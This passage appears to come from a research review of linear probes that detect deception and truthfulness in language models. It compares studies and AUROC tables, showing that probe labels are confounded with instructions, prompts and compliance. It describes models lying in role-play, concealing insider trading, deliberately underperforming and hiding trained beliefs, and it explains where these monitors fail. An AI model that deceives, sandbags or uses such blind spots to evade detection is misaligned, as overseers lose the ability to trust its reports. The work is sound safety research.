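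In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that one instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The same factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, follows each instruction. The probe reads the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement and predicts which instruction came before it.

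A deception probe trained on simple facts reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading. It is a logistic probe with a ridge penalty of λ = 10 on normalised activations, according to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), which followed the same recipe. The share of deceptive answers the probe catches is less certain. The original figure was at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reported a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

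The label in this design records the instruction, not whether the statement is false, since the same statement appears in both classes. The probe could therefore learn the model's intention to deceive, the role of a deceptive person, or just the presence of an instruction to lie. High scores on new scenarios can't show which of these it learned if the scenarios that lead to lies also contain pressure to lie.

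### Eight earlier probes on answers given in role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. They used 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania, with about 100 yes/no questions each. Three language models answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses in total. The "true" answer is the one the model gives consistently as an assistant, provided it is also factually correct.

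In the basic test, each answer appears after the system prompt that produced it. Every false answer comes from a character and every true one from the assistant, so a probe could pass by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both answers appear after the character's prompt.

They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

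- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, so the model finds a wrong answer more likely.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt describes someone who privately believes a falsehood, for example that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive examples. Two rows are for the same earlier probe, with and without a chat format, and the last row is for a new probe.

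| Training data | Own prompt | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction, logistic | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction, principal direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
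| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
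| Statements plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column. When both answers have the same prompt, the logistic probe trained on instructions falls from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt hardly changes. In its training data, true and false answers shared the same prompt, so the prompt could not predict the label.

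All but one of the earlier probes score below chance on compliance. The exception scores 0.956 there but 0.196 and 0.000 in other columns, so it probably tracks compliance too, with the opposite sign. The probes may be detecting bad answers in general, since "(13)" is a bad answer to someone who asked for square brackets. But that is a different concept from falsehood, and a lie detector should distinguish the two.

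### Truth probes fitted only where the model complies

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem with a simple game. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival, using a letter code that changes in every trial. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe fitted to ally trials is also a prescribed-answer probe. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must sum to 1 on rival trials.

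Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted to ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in all three runs. The model therefore still represented the truth in a form that a linear probe could read, despite the first probe's low score.

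The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350. The extra data are unlikely to explain the difference, because more ally trials could not have separated the two labels. The mixed probe also can't be computing the truth from the prescribed answer and the type of listener. If each is coded as 1 or −1, the true bit is their product, as with the piece colours in Othello-GPT, and a linear probe can't compute a product from its two factors.

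The labels alone do not determine which property an ally probe will follow. In two other models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. Jayabahu also tried 14 wordings of the instructions on Llama-3.1-8B. For one wording, a newly fitted ally probe and one reused from another wording were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, a difference that no validation score from ally trials could have predicted.

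Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so the result does not depend entirely on copying. But Gemma gave rivals false answers much less consistently in this version.

### Correct answers and answers the model believes

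Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so a correctness probe may detect the model's own judgement rather than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on four language models with mathematics and film questions. For each question, Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer, then asked the model in a separate step whether each was correct. The test used only answers that the model confidently misjudged, either by rejecting a correct answer or by endorsing an incorrect one.

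Lu computed the difference in means between correct and incorrect answers on one subject and applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers that the language model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. In Lu's model of the activations, this happens when self-judgement changes them more than correctness does (s > 1 in the two-property example). Confident misjudgements may be rare in ordinary use, so a probe like this could still predict correctness well on average. But it would fail on the errors that the language model cannot recognise, where an independent check would be most useful.

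### One deception probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that different kinds of deception need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of statements for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the content. A simpler explanation is that the instructions define the label, so changing them changes what the probe learns, while changing the statements does not.

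They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so at least part of the advantage is real. On artificial data with a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Specialised probes are therefore useful when the kind of deception to expect is known, but their labels can still be confounded.

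### Training data that separates the properties

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the concept and the suspected confounder disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for their new probe. Two thirds of its training data are true and false statements, half of them negated, given in reply to a request for a fact. In the remaining third, the system prompt contains an instruction to answer a yes/no question wrongly, and the data include both answers, each labelled by whether it is factually correct. If truth and compliance agree in the first two thirds and disagree in the last, adding the last third lowers their correlation from 1 to about 0.33.

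The new probe's perfect scores on the three conflict tests are not surprising, since its training data had similar conflicts. Its score of 0.976 on role-play answers with a shared prompt is better evidence, because the probe had not been trained on any characters. It also scored at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on the other two language models.

Adding a contrast to the training data removes only the confounders that the contrast separates from the concept. The two probes trained on plain statements were also trained on negated statements, which prevents them from confusing truth with affirmative wording, but they still scored 0.070 and 0.105 on compliance. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 on role-play answers with a shared prompt, so some other confounder must be responsible for that low score.

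Varied training data alone does not ensure that a probe tracks the intended concept on new data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any of four test sets. On one set, where models deny knowing how to do something dangerous, five types of probe had AUROCs of only 0.12 to 0.19. Probes trained on part of that set, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95.

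Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. Confounded labels are a simpler explanation. The lies they used came from the same source as the training data for von Klinski and colleagues' repeat-or-contradict probe, which scored 0.032 on compliance. If these probes also treat compliant answers as true, they will get this test set backwards, because safety training encourages the model to deny having dangerous knowledge.

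Restricting the directions a probe can use may help when new training data are unavailable. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other deception datasets.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
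| Trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars then kept only 8 to 15 of the role-play data's top 100 principal directions and refitted the probe to the role-play labels. This raised the AUROC to 0.929 for insider-trading reports and 0.832 for deliberate underperformance. So a transferable direction exists, but finding it this way required labels from the test domain. Without those labels, they asked a language model to describe each principal direction and judge how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 directions it rated highest reached AUROCs of 0.881 for insider-trading reports and 0.662 for deliberate underperformance.

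### Tests on data of a different kind

Testing the place probes on whole continents left out of training revealed limits that a random split had hidden, and truth probes need a similar test. The test set should include all four combinations of true or false and compliant or non-compliant, with a separate AUROC for the cases where the two properties conflict. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for one fixed probe alongside the refitted ones when comparing prompts or models, since a change in score may come from refitting the probe.

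The source of the falsehoods should vary too. Casademunt and colleagues applied instruction-trained probes to Chinese language models that give false answers on censored political topics. For one of two models, the probe was nearly as accurate as asking the model to check the answer. The probe's training data included no political questions, but the researchers chose its instructions and layer partly by testing it on a small set of such questions.

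Cooney and colleagues found much weaker transfer to models that they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They used the models' written reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs they denied. The probes and a classifier based on word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. On the trained models, these fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A shift in the scores relative to the cut-off may explain part of the drop, but a cut-off chosen on instructed lies would still miss many of the trained models' lies or raise many false alarms.
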